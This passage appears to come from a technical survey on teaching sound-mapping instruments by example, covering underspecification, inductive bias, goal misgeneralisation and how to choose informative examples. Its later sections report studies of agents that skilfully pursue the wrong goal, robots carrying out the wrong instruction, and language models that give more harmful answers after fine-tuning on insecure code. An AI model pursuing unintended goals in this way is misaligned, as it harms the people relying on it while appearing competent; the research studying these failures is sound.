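Both systems combine shared and personal elements. The touchpad instrument's encoder learned from other people's sketches, so the user's own pairs control only the last step. SketchSynth lets users drop features or reconnect them. Perhaps the best compromise is to start with a shared mapping and let each user correct it with examples, which is close to the "briefing" stage that Löbbers and colleagues propose. I expect this to help most with common qualities such as noisiness, where a shared mapping is a reasonable start, and least with private associations, where the musician would spend her time undoing the shared mapping.

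### Moving to a sound, or moving before there is one

Users usually record a pair by choosing a sound and then a gesture to go with it, which is difficult for people who think about sound through movement. In *mapping by demonstration*, a method associated with Jules Françoise, the user listens to a sound and moves as it suggests. The system records the sound and movement together and learns how they relate. Fiebrink and Caramiaux note that examples recorded this way can match a person's bodily sense of how gesture and sound belong together.

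Françoise also modelled how gestures change over time. One of his systems divides a gesture into preparation, attack, sustain and release, and learns a separate *Markov model* for each phase. A Markov model describes how likely each position is to follow the one before. The system works out which phase the performer is in and uses it to control the sound, so the same hand position can have different effects at the start and end of a gesture. His methods can learn from small training sets, and they let users adjust how closely the model follows the recorded movements.

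Some artists don't know what they want a gesture to do until they hear it. Murray-Browne and Tigas (2021), in *Latent Mappings*, argue that recording pairs of gestures and sounds forces such people to decide too early. Their alternative uses no target sounds. Murray-Browne improvised movement for half an hour a day over six weeks, recording 16 hours with a depth camera that tracks 25 joints. Each pose gives 75 numbers, which a variational autoencoder learned to compress to 16. Murray-Browne and Tigas then connected these 16 numbers to synthesiser settings in a way they call "somewhat arbitrary", avoiding only controls such as master volume that could mask the effect of the others.

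Murray-Browne and Tigas wanted similar movements to give similar outputs, different movements to give different outputs, and the performer to be able to reach the whole output range. Training starts from random weights, so each run produces a new mapping to explore. Three dancers tried the system for 5 to 14 hours each. The researchers observed that each dancer found a distinctive way of performing, but that all three adapted to the camera, for instance by relying more on extending their limbs than on facial expressions. Two days in, the researchers added a hand-built detector for sudden movements because the continuous outputs couldn't trigger individual notes.

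It's hard to say what would count as a departure from the user's intent in such a system, because there is no intended mapping during training. A dancer forms one when she finds a sound she likes and expects the same movement to produce it again. Consistency then matters more than novelty, and she may need ordinary paired examples to keep that movement linked to that sound.

The input can also be words. In *Interactive Machine Learning for Generative Models*, Shimizu, Olowe and colleagues let users label a few generated drum sounds with their own descriptions. A ready-made language model turns each description into 384 numbers, and a small neural network learns to map these to the 512 numbers that a sound generator turns into a drum sound or loop. A user who has labelled one loop "straight" and another "groovy" can then ask for something between the two, or for "extremely groovy".

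This lets a user call a drum "squishy" even if no one else agrees. However, Shimizu and colleagues warn that users may label sounds inconsistently, and that the mapping won't work for every description. The generator can also change things the user didn't mention. When the researchers used the method on pictures of faces, turning up a slider for "elder" also changed other features, such as smiling. With only a few labels, the system has little evidence about which differences between the examples the word refers to.

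### Controlling audio generators

These newer systems often generate audio with a neural network instead of a synthesiser with labelled controls. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes small models that run on a laptop and turn points in a latent space into sound. In practice, a performer needs to know what a movement changes and how quickly the sound responds.

Zheng and colleagues connected their sketch encoder to a model of this kind, RAVE, trained on organ recordings. In this setup, the Wekinator maps 32 numbers describing a drawing to 16 numbers describing a sound. Those 16 are hard to set by hand because none has an obvious meaning, so the program includes a button that randomises them. The musician presses it until she hears something she likes and then draws what she hears. She still has to find a sound before she can use it in an example, but she no longer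 has to be able to build it.

Each of those examples represents a single moment of sound. *Latent Terrain* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to whole recordings. The user draws a path on a flat surface and pairs it with a recording, which an encoder has turned into a sequence of points in a latent space. A neural network learns to map each position on the surface to a point in that space, and the user can then play the sound by moving a pen over the surface. The sound depends on the pen's position, not on what the drawing looks like.

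An ordinary network smooths the sound too much. The latent values of a drum recording change rapidly, and networks tend to learn slow changes more easily than fast ones, a tendency called *spectral bias*. Zheng and colleagues counter it by first passing each position v through waves of many frequencies:

γ(v) = [sin(2πBv), cos(2πBv)],

where B is a table of random numbers with spread σ. A larger σ gives the network faster waves to build with. With the audio model Stable Audio Open, they measured how far a set of reconstructed drum sounds was from the originals, where lower is better. The distance was 28.2 with the ordinary network and 2.4 with the added waves, almost as low as the 2.3 they got by encoding and decoding the recordings without any mapping.

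This accuracy applies to recordings the network had learned. σ also affects what the network produces between the user's paths. Too low a value makes the surface flat and dull, while too high a value lets the network fit the paths but produces noisy results elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues let the user choose σ and suggest values from 0.1 to 1. They estimate that ten seconds of audio takes about 1.2 minutes of training, although their speed measurements imply closer to 14 seconds. Either time is short enough for the user to change the paths and retrain.

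A voice can be mapped to other sounds more directly. *Sketch2Sound* (Flores García, Nieto and colleagues, 2024) lets a user imitate a sound vocally and describe it in words. The system measures the loudness, brightness and pitch of the imitation over time, and a generator makes the described sound follow these curves. Because the voice and the result share these qualities, the user doesn't need to invent an association or record any pairs. The system learned by measuring the same qualities in ordinary sound recordings and generating sounds to match.

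But people can't imitate an explosion exactly, and a literal copy includes the parts they got wrong. Flores García and colleagues therefore smoothed the curves by random amounts during training, using windows of up to about 0.6 seconds. In tests on roughly 10,000 imitations, the unsmoothed version followed the voice more closely, with an average pitch error of 0.45 semitones compared with 1.49 for the smoothed version. But it matched the text less well, scoring 0.152 compared with 0.211, and it sounded "speechlike". These are automatic scores, not listeners' judgements, but they show how a system can follow an example too closely. Users can choose the amount of smoothing for each sound, which lets them control how literally the system takes their performance.

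*Live Music Diffusion Models* (Novack, Brade and colleagues, 2026) brings this control into live playing by adapting existing music generators to produce audio in short blocks, each continuing from the last. The system accepts text, rough control curves and the sound of another instrument, and runs on a gaming laptop. Musicians have used it to transform their improvisation as they play. Its main advantage for specification is that players who hear something unwanted can adjust during the music instead of waiting for a finished clip.

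### Departures introduced by the parts

A mapping with an encoder has the form f(x) = h(g(x)), where g turns the drawing into features and h does everything after that. If two drawings have the same features, g(x₁) = g(x₂), they must produce the same sound whatever h the learner finds. If the musician wants different sounds for them, at least one will be wrong. Features are seldom exactly equal, but the same problem occurs when they are close. If h changes its output by at most L for each unit of change in the features, then

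|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L × |g(x₁) − g(x₂)|.

Separating two drawings with similar features therefore requires a large L, which also makes the instrument more sensitive to a trembling hand. With an autoencoder, the musician can sometimes see what is missing by running the decoder and looking at the rebuilt drawing. If a small dot that mattered to her has disappeared, adding more pairs won't help much, and she needs to use a different encoder or draw a bigger dot.

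Sometimes the drawing is clear but the output medium doesn't contain the sound. A generator trained only on organ music is unlikely to produce a convincing snare drum, however good the mapping is. Search systems are more limited still, because they can return only recordings already in their collection. This limit applies even to a perfect version of the models that Bhattacharjee, Plachouras and colleagues (2026) train in *Finetuning Strategies for Querying Sounds by Vocal Imitation*, which find recordings that match a vocal imitation. To check whether the medium is the problem, the musician can ignore the drawing and try to produce the sound with the output controls. If she can't, the mapping is unlikely to produce it either.

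A system made of several parts can fail even when each part passes its own test. Suppose a classifier recognises drawings that people call "sharp", meaning angular, and a synthesiser has a collection of sounds labelled "sharp", meaning slightly too high in pitch. Both could be 100% accurate, and the instrument would still play an out-of-tune note for a jagged drawing. Errors in the parts also compound. If a classifier is right 84% of the time and listeners accept 70% of the sounds chosen for a correct label, only about 59% of drawings get both an accurate label and an acceptable sound, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated.

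Recording pairs of drawings and finished sounds gives some protection against this. The musician using the touchpad instrument judges each pair by listening to the finished sound, so no word such as "noisy" has to mean the same thing in two places. If a slider does something unexpected in the synthesiser, she hears it while recording and can choose another setting. The SketchSynth prototype had no such step, because its classifier learned to match drawings to descriptions and was not trained on whether the resulting sound was right.

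## Why a mapping that fits every example can still be wrong

Suppose the features capture what the musician cares about, the synthesiser can make the sounds she wants, and the learned mapping reproduces all her examples exactly. A new sketch may still produce the wrong sound, because many mappings agree on the examples but differ elsewhere, and the examples can't show which one she had in mind.

### The consistent set

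Let F be all the mappings a learner could produce, and let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be the user's examples. The *consistent set*, also known as the version space, contains every mapping in F that agrees with all of them:

C = {f in F : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n}

Each new example removes from C any mapping that disagrees with it, so more examples can shrink C but never enlarge it. They rarely reduce it to a single mapping. Suppose there are only ten possible sketches and each can have either a dull or a bright sound, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible mappings. After the musician has chosen sounds for six of the sketches, 2⁴ = 16 mappings remain. For any of the other four sketches, eight of these mappings give a dull sound and eight a bright one, so her six choices provide no reason to prefer either. A musician might store twenty sketches, but the touchpad's 64-by-64 picture allows 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ different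 drawings even in pure black and white.

A learner that considers only a narrow family of mappings needs fewer examples. For instance, two points determine a straight line. But if the user's mapping isn't in that family, the learner can't find it, no matter how many examples it gets.

The consistent set doesn't have to shrink to one mapping, as long as the remaining ones agree on the inputs the user will meet. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes someone who wanted to pull phone numbers out of messy spreadsheet cells. One program looks for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters. Another looks for the same pattern but accepts only digits in place of the characters. The two may well give the same results on every row of her spreadsheet, in which case she has no reason to care which one she gets.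 Problems arise when a user meets a *distinguishing input*, which is an input on which two mappings in the consistent set give different outputs.

### Three sketches on a diagonal

In the toy instrument, the musician wants brightness to equal jaggedness. She records three sketches:

| Jaggedness | Ink density | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

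A jagged scribble can easily use more ink than a smooth curve, so jaggedness and the amount of ink may increase together without the user noticing.

Suppose the learner considers only rules of the form

brightness = a × jaggedness + b × density.

The first example requires 0.1a + 0.1b = 0.1, which means a + b = 1. The other two examples give the same equation. The consistent set therefore contains every rule with a + b = 1, including the musician's own rule (a = 1, b = 0) and one that ignores jaggedness (a = 0, b = 1).

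Now she draws a jagged shape with very little ink, at (0.9, 0.1). A consistent rule gives it a brightness of

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.

She means 0.9, but this expression can take any value, depending on a. Her three examples put no limit on how bright the new sketch should sound.

A common way to choose is to take the rule with the *minimum norm*, meaning the smallest a² + b². Replacing b with 1 − a gives

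a² + (1 − a)² = 2(a − 0.5)² + 0.5,

which is smallest when a = b = 0.5. The new sketch gets a brightness of 0.5. In general, the learned brightness is off by half the difference between density and jaggedness, so the instrument is right on the diagonal and gets worse with distance from it.

This choice often happens without anyone asking for it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out for a similar model that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, finds the minimum-norm fit when the weights start at zero. In the toy instrument, each step of gradient descent changes a in proportion to jaggedness and b in proportion to density. These are equal in every example, so a and b always change by the same amount and stay equal if they start equal. If a started at 0.6 and b at 0,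 the gap of 0.6 would remain after training, giving a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and the new sketch would get 0.74.

The choice of units also affects the result. If the software recorded ink density as a percentage, from 0 to 100, the minimum-norm rule would rely almost entirely on density, because it prefers small weights and a large number needs only a tiny weight to fit the examples. The same sketch would then get a brightness of about 0.1. If the software recorded jaggedness as a percentage instead, the brightness would be about 0.9, which happens to be what the musician wanted.

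*Cross-validation* doesn't detect any of this. The leave-one-out version trains on all the examples except one, tests the result on the missing one, and repeats this for each example. If the musician leaves out the sketch at (0.9, 0.9), the other two still require a + b = 1, so the learner returns a = b = 0.5 and correctly predicts 0.9. The same happens when either of the others is left out, so the reported error is zero. It would still be zero on a thousand more test sketches from the diagonal, but adding one example off the diagonal would determine a and b.

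### What the learner adds

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one member of the consistent set to the others. It includes the family of rules under consideration, the features and their units, the starting weights and the training procedure. Every learner needs some inductive bias, because without it a learner given the ten sketches would have no basis for choosing a sound for the other four.

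Learning methods usually favor simple mappings, but simplicity can be measured in different ways. The minimum-norm learner minimizes the size of the weights, so it divides the weight evenly between the two features. A learner that minimized the number of features would use only one. That would exclude the half-and-half rule but wouldn't determine whether to use jaggedness or density.

Gulwani had to write such preferences down. His system, which became the FlashFill feature in Excel, learns to edit text from examples that the user types into a column. If the input is "425-706-7709" and the output is "706", a program that fits the example could take the second number, the second-to-last group of letters or digits, or whatever lies between the first and last hyphens. It could also ignore the input and print "706" in every row. On "235 7654", which has no area code, the second number is 7654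 but the second-to-last group is 235.

FlashFill compactly stores a huge number of programs that fit the examples and uses Occam's razor to rank simpler ones higher. Programs rank higher if they have fewer pieces, if they copy text from the input rather than print fixed text, or if they find a position by the pattern around it rather than by counting characters from the start. Gulwani admits that some of these choices are subjective but says they have worked well.

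Gulwani's colleague Ben Zorn wanted to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder. His examples copied the number of visits for those pages and gave zero for the rest. FlashFill produced the right answers, and Gulwani found that it was counting slashes only when he inspected the program. Every picture page's address had six slashes, and no other page's address had that many. The program would miss a photo stored directly in the folder, whose address has five slashes, and would include a research paper stored one folder deeper than usual. FlashFill's language for writing programs had no built-in way to look for the word "pictures", so the mapping Zorn intended wasn't in the consistent set.

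Neural networks have no written ranking, so researchers infer their preferences from what they learn first. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, describes evidence that networks first learn the average differences between classes, then how pairs of features vary together, and later more complicated patterns. They also tend to learn slow changes before fast ones. This spectral bias blurred the drum sounds in *Latent Terrain*. *Position* also cautions that networks may instead be learning whichever patterns occur most often, and that simple patterns may be common in natural data.

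Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for simple rules as a trade-off between the length of the rule and the length of the corrections needed where the rule gets the data wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and a better rule takes 100. If correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes an average of 0.25 bits per example, the better rule gives a shorter total description after 320 examples. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks trained on partly artificial data moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. However, a shortcut that makes no mistakes on the examples needs no corrections, so more examples of the same kind won't displace it.

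### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether large trained systems have the same problem as the toy instrument. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. This is a stricter comparison than fitting the examples, because every model has also passed an ordinary test.

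They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. They also took BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection of images, and ran its final stage of training 30 times from different starting points. They gave all the models *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to reveal particular weaknesses. Some used heavily distorted versions of the original test images. Another, ObjectNet, used photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

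| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

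For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of scores between copies was more than 20 times larger on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was of little use for predicting its score on distorted ones. Copies with similar total scores also gave different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

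Still, every copy of ResNet-50 lost around 56 percentage points on pixelated images, give or take a few. Because all the copies share this loss, it must come from something they have in common, such as the training images or the design of the network, and not from the random seed. The toy instrument behaves the same way. Starting its weights at zero produces the same wrong rule every time, and changing the starting weights only changes how wrong the rule is.

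The variation can matter a great deal in use. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on whether a profession employs mostly men or mostly women. The correlation between a model's gender associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In another test, ten versions of a model for detecting eye disease varied more in accuracy when the images came from a type of camera missing from their training data.

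D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these underspecified problems from ones where the training data favor the wrong rule. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with ink before photographing them, so a model that uses the ink to detect cancer will score better on such photographs than one that ignores it. In an underspecified problem, the intended mapping scores the same as the shortcut, and nothing in the training procedure favors it.

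Later work has found larger effects. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the starting weights or the order of the training data did not change accuracy on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the largest group of models varied by at least 10%, and the biggest difference was over 90%. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers took copies of a language model saved at different points in its original training and trained each one further on the same examples of insecure code. Some copies became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, and others became slightly safer.

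Training many copies and keeping the best one isn't a reliable solution. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that small changes to an image won't alter a model's answer. Among classifiers of handwritten digits, the copies that did best on one test set also did well on another, but for classifiers of frost on Mars, the correlation between scores on the two test sets fell as low as 31.1%.

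Several systems built from the same examples may agree with each other even when the examples are insufficient. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models incomplete descriptions of short programming tasks and asked for ten programs for each. On one set of tasks, all ten programs behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the tasks, so a user comparing them would see no sign that the description was incomplete. The models did better when the descriptions included examples of inputs and outputs, but the problem didn't disappear.

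### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game for testing how well learned behaviour carries over to new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original design, in which a character starts at the far left and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The *agent*, the program that controls the character, learns by reinforcement learning. It gets no examples of the right moves, only a reward for reaching the coin, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

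Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

More levels of the same kind didn't help. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. When the coin moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. 100,000 levels with the coin at the end are no better than three sketches on a diagonal for telling the two goals apart.

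Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to go right or to reach the wall at the end. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of the agent had learned different rules that fitted the training levels without involving the coin.

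In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was then offered a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this departs from what the user meant depends on whether she wanted lines or yellow things.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why a small share of varied levels isn't always enough. If training stops once an agent is within 3% of the best possible score, and the coin is somewhere else in only 2% of levels, an agent that always runs right can still meet that threshold. Their theorem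 shows that such an agent is possible but doesn't show that training will produce one, so it doesn't contradict the 2% result.

One proposed fix is to train the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score, since an agent that ignores the coin will do badly wherever the coin has moved. In theory this rules out the wrong goal. In experiments it worked better than ordinary training but sometimes failed. It also assumes that the designer can produce such levels and reward the right behaviour in them, which is harder outside a game.

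Robots trained on human demonstrations make similar mistakes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked three robot systems in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, which was a task from a different part of their training data. In a test on a real robot, Xing and colleagues trained a system on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and demonstrations of a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction.

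The systems in the simulator had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings. Xing and colleagues blame the way it combines separate batches, each with little variety and little in common with the others. For two batches that share no viewpoints or tasks, they measure how strongly viewpoint and task are linked as

link = 4 / (V + 4),

where V adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each batch, in bits. If each batch has one viewpoint and one task, V is 0 and the link is 1, its maximum. With eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common tasks in each batch, V is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. But the viewpoint still reveals which batch a recording came from, and so which eight tasks are possible. Removing that clue requires batches that share viewpoints, which Xing and colleagues also recommend.

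### Capable but wrong

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains capable on an unfamiliar level but pursues something other than the intended goal. Getting stuck or falling into lava would instead be a failure of capability. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates this with CoinRun, where the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin.

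Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent gets low reward but its path is better explained as the pursuit of some goal than as a fixed policy with no goal behind it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that their definition sets no threshold for low reward, so it doesn't determine whether an agent that gets the coin 59% of the time qualifies.

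The definition was tested on a small grid with a target square. One policy had memorised a single route and got lost when its starting point changed. The calculated probability that it was pursuing a goal was only 0.07. The probability was 0.9999 both for a policy that went to the target's old position after the target moved and for one that followed the target to its new position. Measuring how purposeful the behaviour looks can therefore identify the lost policy, but it can't distinguish the right goal from the wrong one.

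This is why a capable system with the wrong rule is harder to notice. Anyone can see that a character has fallen into lava, but only someone who knows the coin mattered can tell that the agent is following the wrong rule. That rule also succeeds by accident whenever the coin lies in the agent's path. Similarly, an instrument that crackles or jumps between notes is obviously faulty, but one using the half-and-half rule responds smoothly and sounds fine until the musician expects a particular sound from a sparse, jagged sketch. A cellist had a similar problem after giving the computer examples that taught it the wrong concept.

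Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach outcomes the incompetent one never would. A robot that smoothly carries out the wrong instruction could do much more harm than an instrument that makes the wrong sound.

### How far better priors help

If the problem comes from the learner's *prior*, its preference among mappings before it sees the user's examples, a better prior should reduce it. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* replaced FlashFill's hand-written ranking with one learned from data. On more than 175 tasks, many of them from Excel help forums, the average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 to 1.48. Spreadsheet users tend to want similar things, so what earlier users meant is a good guide to what the next user means.

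A general preference for simplicity is less dependable. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) argues that it helps large networks generalise but also causes shortcut learning and blurs sharp edges in images. A musician who wants the sound to switch suddenly from dull to bright at a certain jaggedness would have to work against a learner biased toward gradual changes.

Designers can also try to teach a model better preferences before it sees the examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained language models on documents about a "charter" of desired behaviour, then on demonstrations of some of its clauses. Behaviour on the remaining clauses improved inconsistently. The documents had also included demonstrations of those clauses, and the improvement shrank when the researchers replaced them with general descriptions of models following the clauses, so much of the improvement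 had come from further examples rather than better preferences.

Large pretrained models have much richer priors, but a richer prior still has to match the particular user. Two musicians might record the same three sketches with the same three brightness values, one meaning jaggedness and the other ink density. A learner that starts from the same prior and the same weights for both will give them the same instrument. If nine musicians in ten mean jaggedness, a prior that favours jaggedness is sensible. But for the sparse, jagged sketch, it gives the tenth musician a brightness of 0.9 when she meant 0.1, further off than the 0.5 the half-and-half rule would have given her.

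One musician wants a brightness of 0.9 for that sketch and the other wants 0.1, so no prior can satisfy both. Any output will be off by at least 0.4 for one of them. Good results for the first musician don't show that the prior suits the second, and the person using the instrument can't be identified from the three examples.

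## Choosing examples that rule out wrong mappings

The two musicians recorded the same three sketches, but a fourth can show that they want different mappings. Suppose each draws a jagged shape with little ink, with jaggedness 0.9 and ink density 0.1. The musician who wants brightness to follow jaggedness stores a brightness of 0.9, and the one who wants it to follow ink density stores 0.1. Any learner that fits all four examples must then give them different instruments, whatever its prior.

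### What an example is worth

An example is more useful the more mappings it removes from the consistent set C. If every mapping in C already gives the output y for a sketch x, storing the pair (x, y) removes none of them, so x has to be a distinguishing input, one on which the mappings in C disagree.

On the toy instrument, the three diagonal sketches narrowed the possible rules to those with a + b = 1, where a is the weight on jaggedness and b the weight on ink density. Suppose the musician wants brightness to follow jaggedness. If she adds a sketch at (0.7, 0.7) with brightness 0.7, the rule must satisfy 0.7a + 0.7b = 0.7, which is a + b = 1 again. If she adds one at (0.9, 0.1) with brightness 0.9 instead, the rule must also satisfy 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.9. That leaves only a = 1 and b = 0, the rule she wanted.

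In principle, any sketch off the diagonal would do. The sketch (0.6, 0.5) with brightness 0.6 also gives a = 1. But she sets the brightness by ear, and if she stores 0.55 by mistake, the result is a = 0.5, the half-and-half rule she was trying to remove. The same 0.05 error at (0.9, 0.1) gives a = 0.94. An example is more useful when the mappings she wants to tell apart give very different outputs for it.

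### The fewest examples that can work

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples a helpful teacher needs. For a family F of possible mappings, they look for the smallest set of examples that only the intended mapping fits. The *teaching dimension* of F is the size of that set for whichever mapping in F needs the most:

td(F) = max over f in F of (the fewest examples that only f fits).

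Take 100 sketches in order of jaggedness, and suppose the musician wants a dull sound up to some point in the order and a bright sound after it. There are 101 such rules, including "all dull" and "all bright". Two examples are enough to pick out any of them: the last dull sketch and the first bright one. "All dull" and "all bright" need only one each, so the teaching dimension is 2. (If jaggedness could take any value between 0 and 1, two examples would only narrow the threshold to the gap between them.)

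Random examples do much worse because they identify the rule only once they include both sketches next to the boundary. That takes an average of 67 draws from the 100 sketches without repeats. Approximating the rule takes fewer examples. *A Computational Teaching Theory* gives the error as roughly 1/n after n random examples, and 1/2ⁿ if the learner chooses its own examples.

Some simple-looking rules take many examples to teach. Suppose a learner considers the rule "every sketch is bright" and 100 other rules, each of which makes a different sketch the only exception. A musician who wants no exceptions has to store all 100 sketches, because each one rules out only one alternative, but a musician who wants an exception needs to store only that sketch. Goldman and Kearns use a family like this to show how much the number of examples needed can vary between rules. Removing the rule with no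 exceptions lowers the family's teaching dimension, the number of examples its hardest rule needs, from 100 to 1.

Their result for rules with several conditions is more encouraging. Suppose an instrument records five yes-or-no properties of a sketch, and the musician wants a bell if the sketch is both jagged and dense. Each property could be required, forbidden or irrelevant, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. Four examples single out hers:

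| Jagged | Dense | Large | Closed | Drawn fast | Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no | no | no |

The first two sketches both get a bell although they differ in size, closure and speed, so none of those can be a condition. The third differs from the first only in jaggedness, and the fourth only in density. Both lose the bell, so jaggedness and density matter. A rule of this kind needs min(r + 2, n + 1) examples, where r is the number of properties that matter and n is the total number of properties. Adding a hundred irrelevant properties wouldn't change the number of examples here. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) reduce the number to two for any such rule, with learners that also draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples.

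Finding the smallest set of examples is often hard for a computer. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to minimum set cover, in which each possible example "covers" the wrong mappings it removes and the aim is to cover them all with as few examples as possible. No fast exact method is known, but repeatedly taking the example that removes the most remaining mappings gives a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that for some fairly short formulas made only of "and" and "or", even the smallest set grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

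### Knowing what the learner might believe

These counts assume that the teacher knows F, the set of possible mappings. She doesn't have to know which algorithm the learner uses, because the examples must work for any learner that fits them.

A small change to the toy instrument shows how much depends on this. Suppose the learner can also add a multiple of jaggedness × (jaggedness − density), a term that is zero everywhere on the diagonal. The rule

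brightness = 0.1 × jaggedness + 0.9 × density + jaggedness × (jaggedness − density)

fits the three diagonal sketches and the repair at (0.9, 0.1). For a smooth, heavily inked sketch at (0.1, 0.9), it gives a brightness of 0.74 when the musician means 0.1. Storing that sketch with brightness 0.1 removes every wrong rule in the larger family. But she would have to suspect that such rules were possible, and nothing in the instrument's behaviour on her four examples would suggest it.

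Even programmers misjudge what a tool can learn. *Small-Step Live Programming by Example* (2021) studied 13 programmers using a tool that writes short pieces of code from the values they want to see. Their expectations did not match the tool's abilities, a mismatch the paper calls the "user-synthesizer gap". A user who misjudges the tool may give examples to rule out mappings it could never produce, or keep adding examples for a mapping it can't represent.

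### Putting this into practice

A musician can't list the rules a neural network might learn, but she can borrow from the way the four bell examples work.

To test whether each property matters, she has to start from a sketch that gets the bell and take away one condition at a time. If she starts from a smooth, sparse sketch, making it only jagged or only dense doesn't produce a bell, so her examples are still consistent with an instrument that never plays one. This method takes at least one example per relevant property. She also has to be able to control each property separately, but on the touchpad instrument, making a line more jagged probably changes many of the 32 numbers at once.

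*Near misses* are inputs that closely resemble an example but should get a different output. They locate boundaries, as the two neighbouring sketches did on the line of 100. They also force the musician to decide borderline cases she may not have considered, where she is most likely to be inconsistent. On an instrument with continuous outputs, near misses make the sound more sensitive to a trembling hand.

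Examples should cover the range she intends to play. The flat stretches at both ends of the jaggedness scale appeared because she recorded no examples below 0.2 or above 0.8. Recording every combination of extremes takes four examples with two features and 1,024 with ten. With ten, she'll have to leave most combinations out, so she should prioritize the ones she is likely to draw.

Properties that shouldn't affect the answer should also vary across the examples. Zhou's *Exploiting and Guiding User Interaction in Interactive Machine Teaching* (2022) describes a camera system that had learned to recognise a cup. It gave the right answer with about 70% confidence, but a map of the parts of the picture it relied on highlighted the user's masked face. Showing the cup sometimes without the face, and the same face with other objects, would make the face less useful as a clue. For rules like the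 bell, the musician can vary all the irrelevant properties together by adding one more example. A neural network working from raw pictures will usually need more variety, and each new background or position takes time to set up.

### How people choose examples

Without guidance, people rarely start with examples near a boundary. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects it could pick up with one hand. Each person arranged photographs of objects along a ruler by how graspable they were, labelled them, and then held up as few cards for the robot as they thought necessary. The robot did not learn, so its responses could not influence them.

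Twenty people started with the object they considered most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Nobody started near their own boundary between graspable and not graspable, where two cards would in theory have been enough, and people used about eight cards on average. Khan and colleagues classified 14 people as starting from the two extremes and working inwards, and 14 as moving from one end towards the other. The remaining three showed only graspable objects. All three were in the group allowed to explain themselves in ordinary language and may have felt they had already stated the rule, but three people are too few to conclude much.

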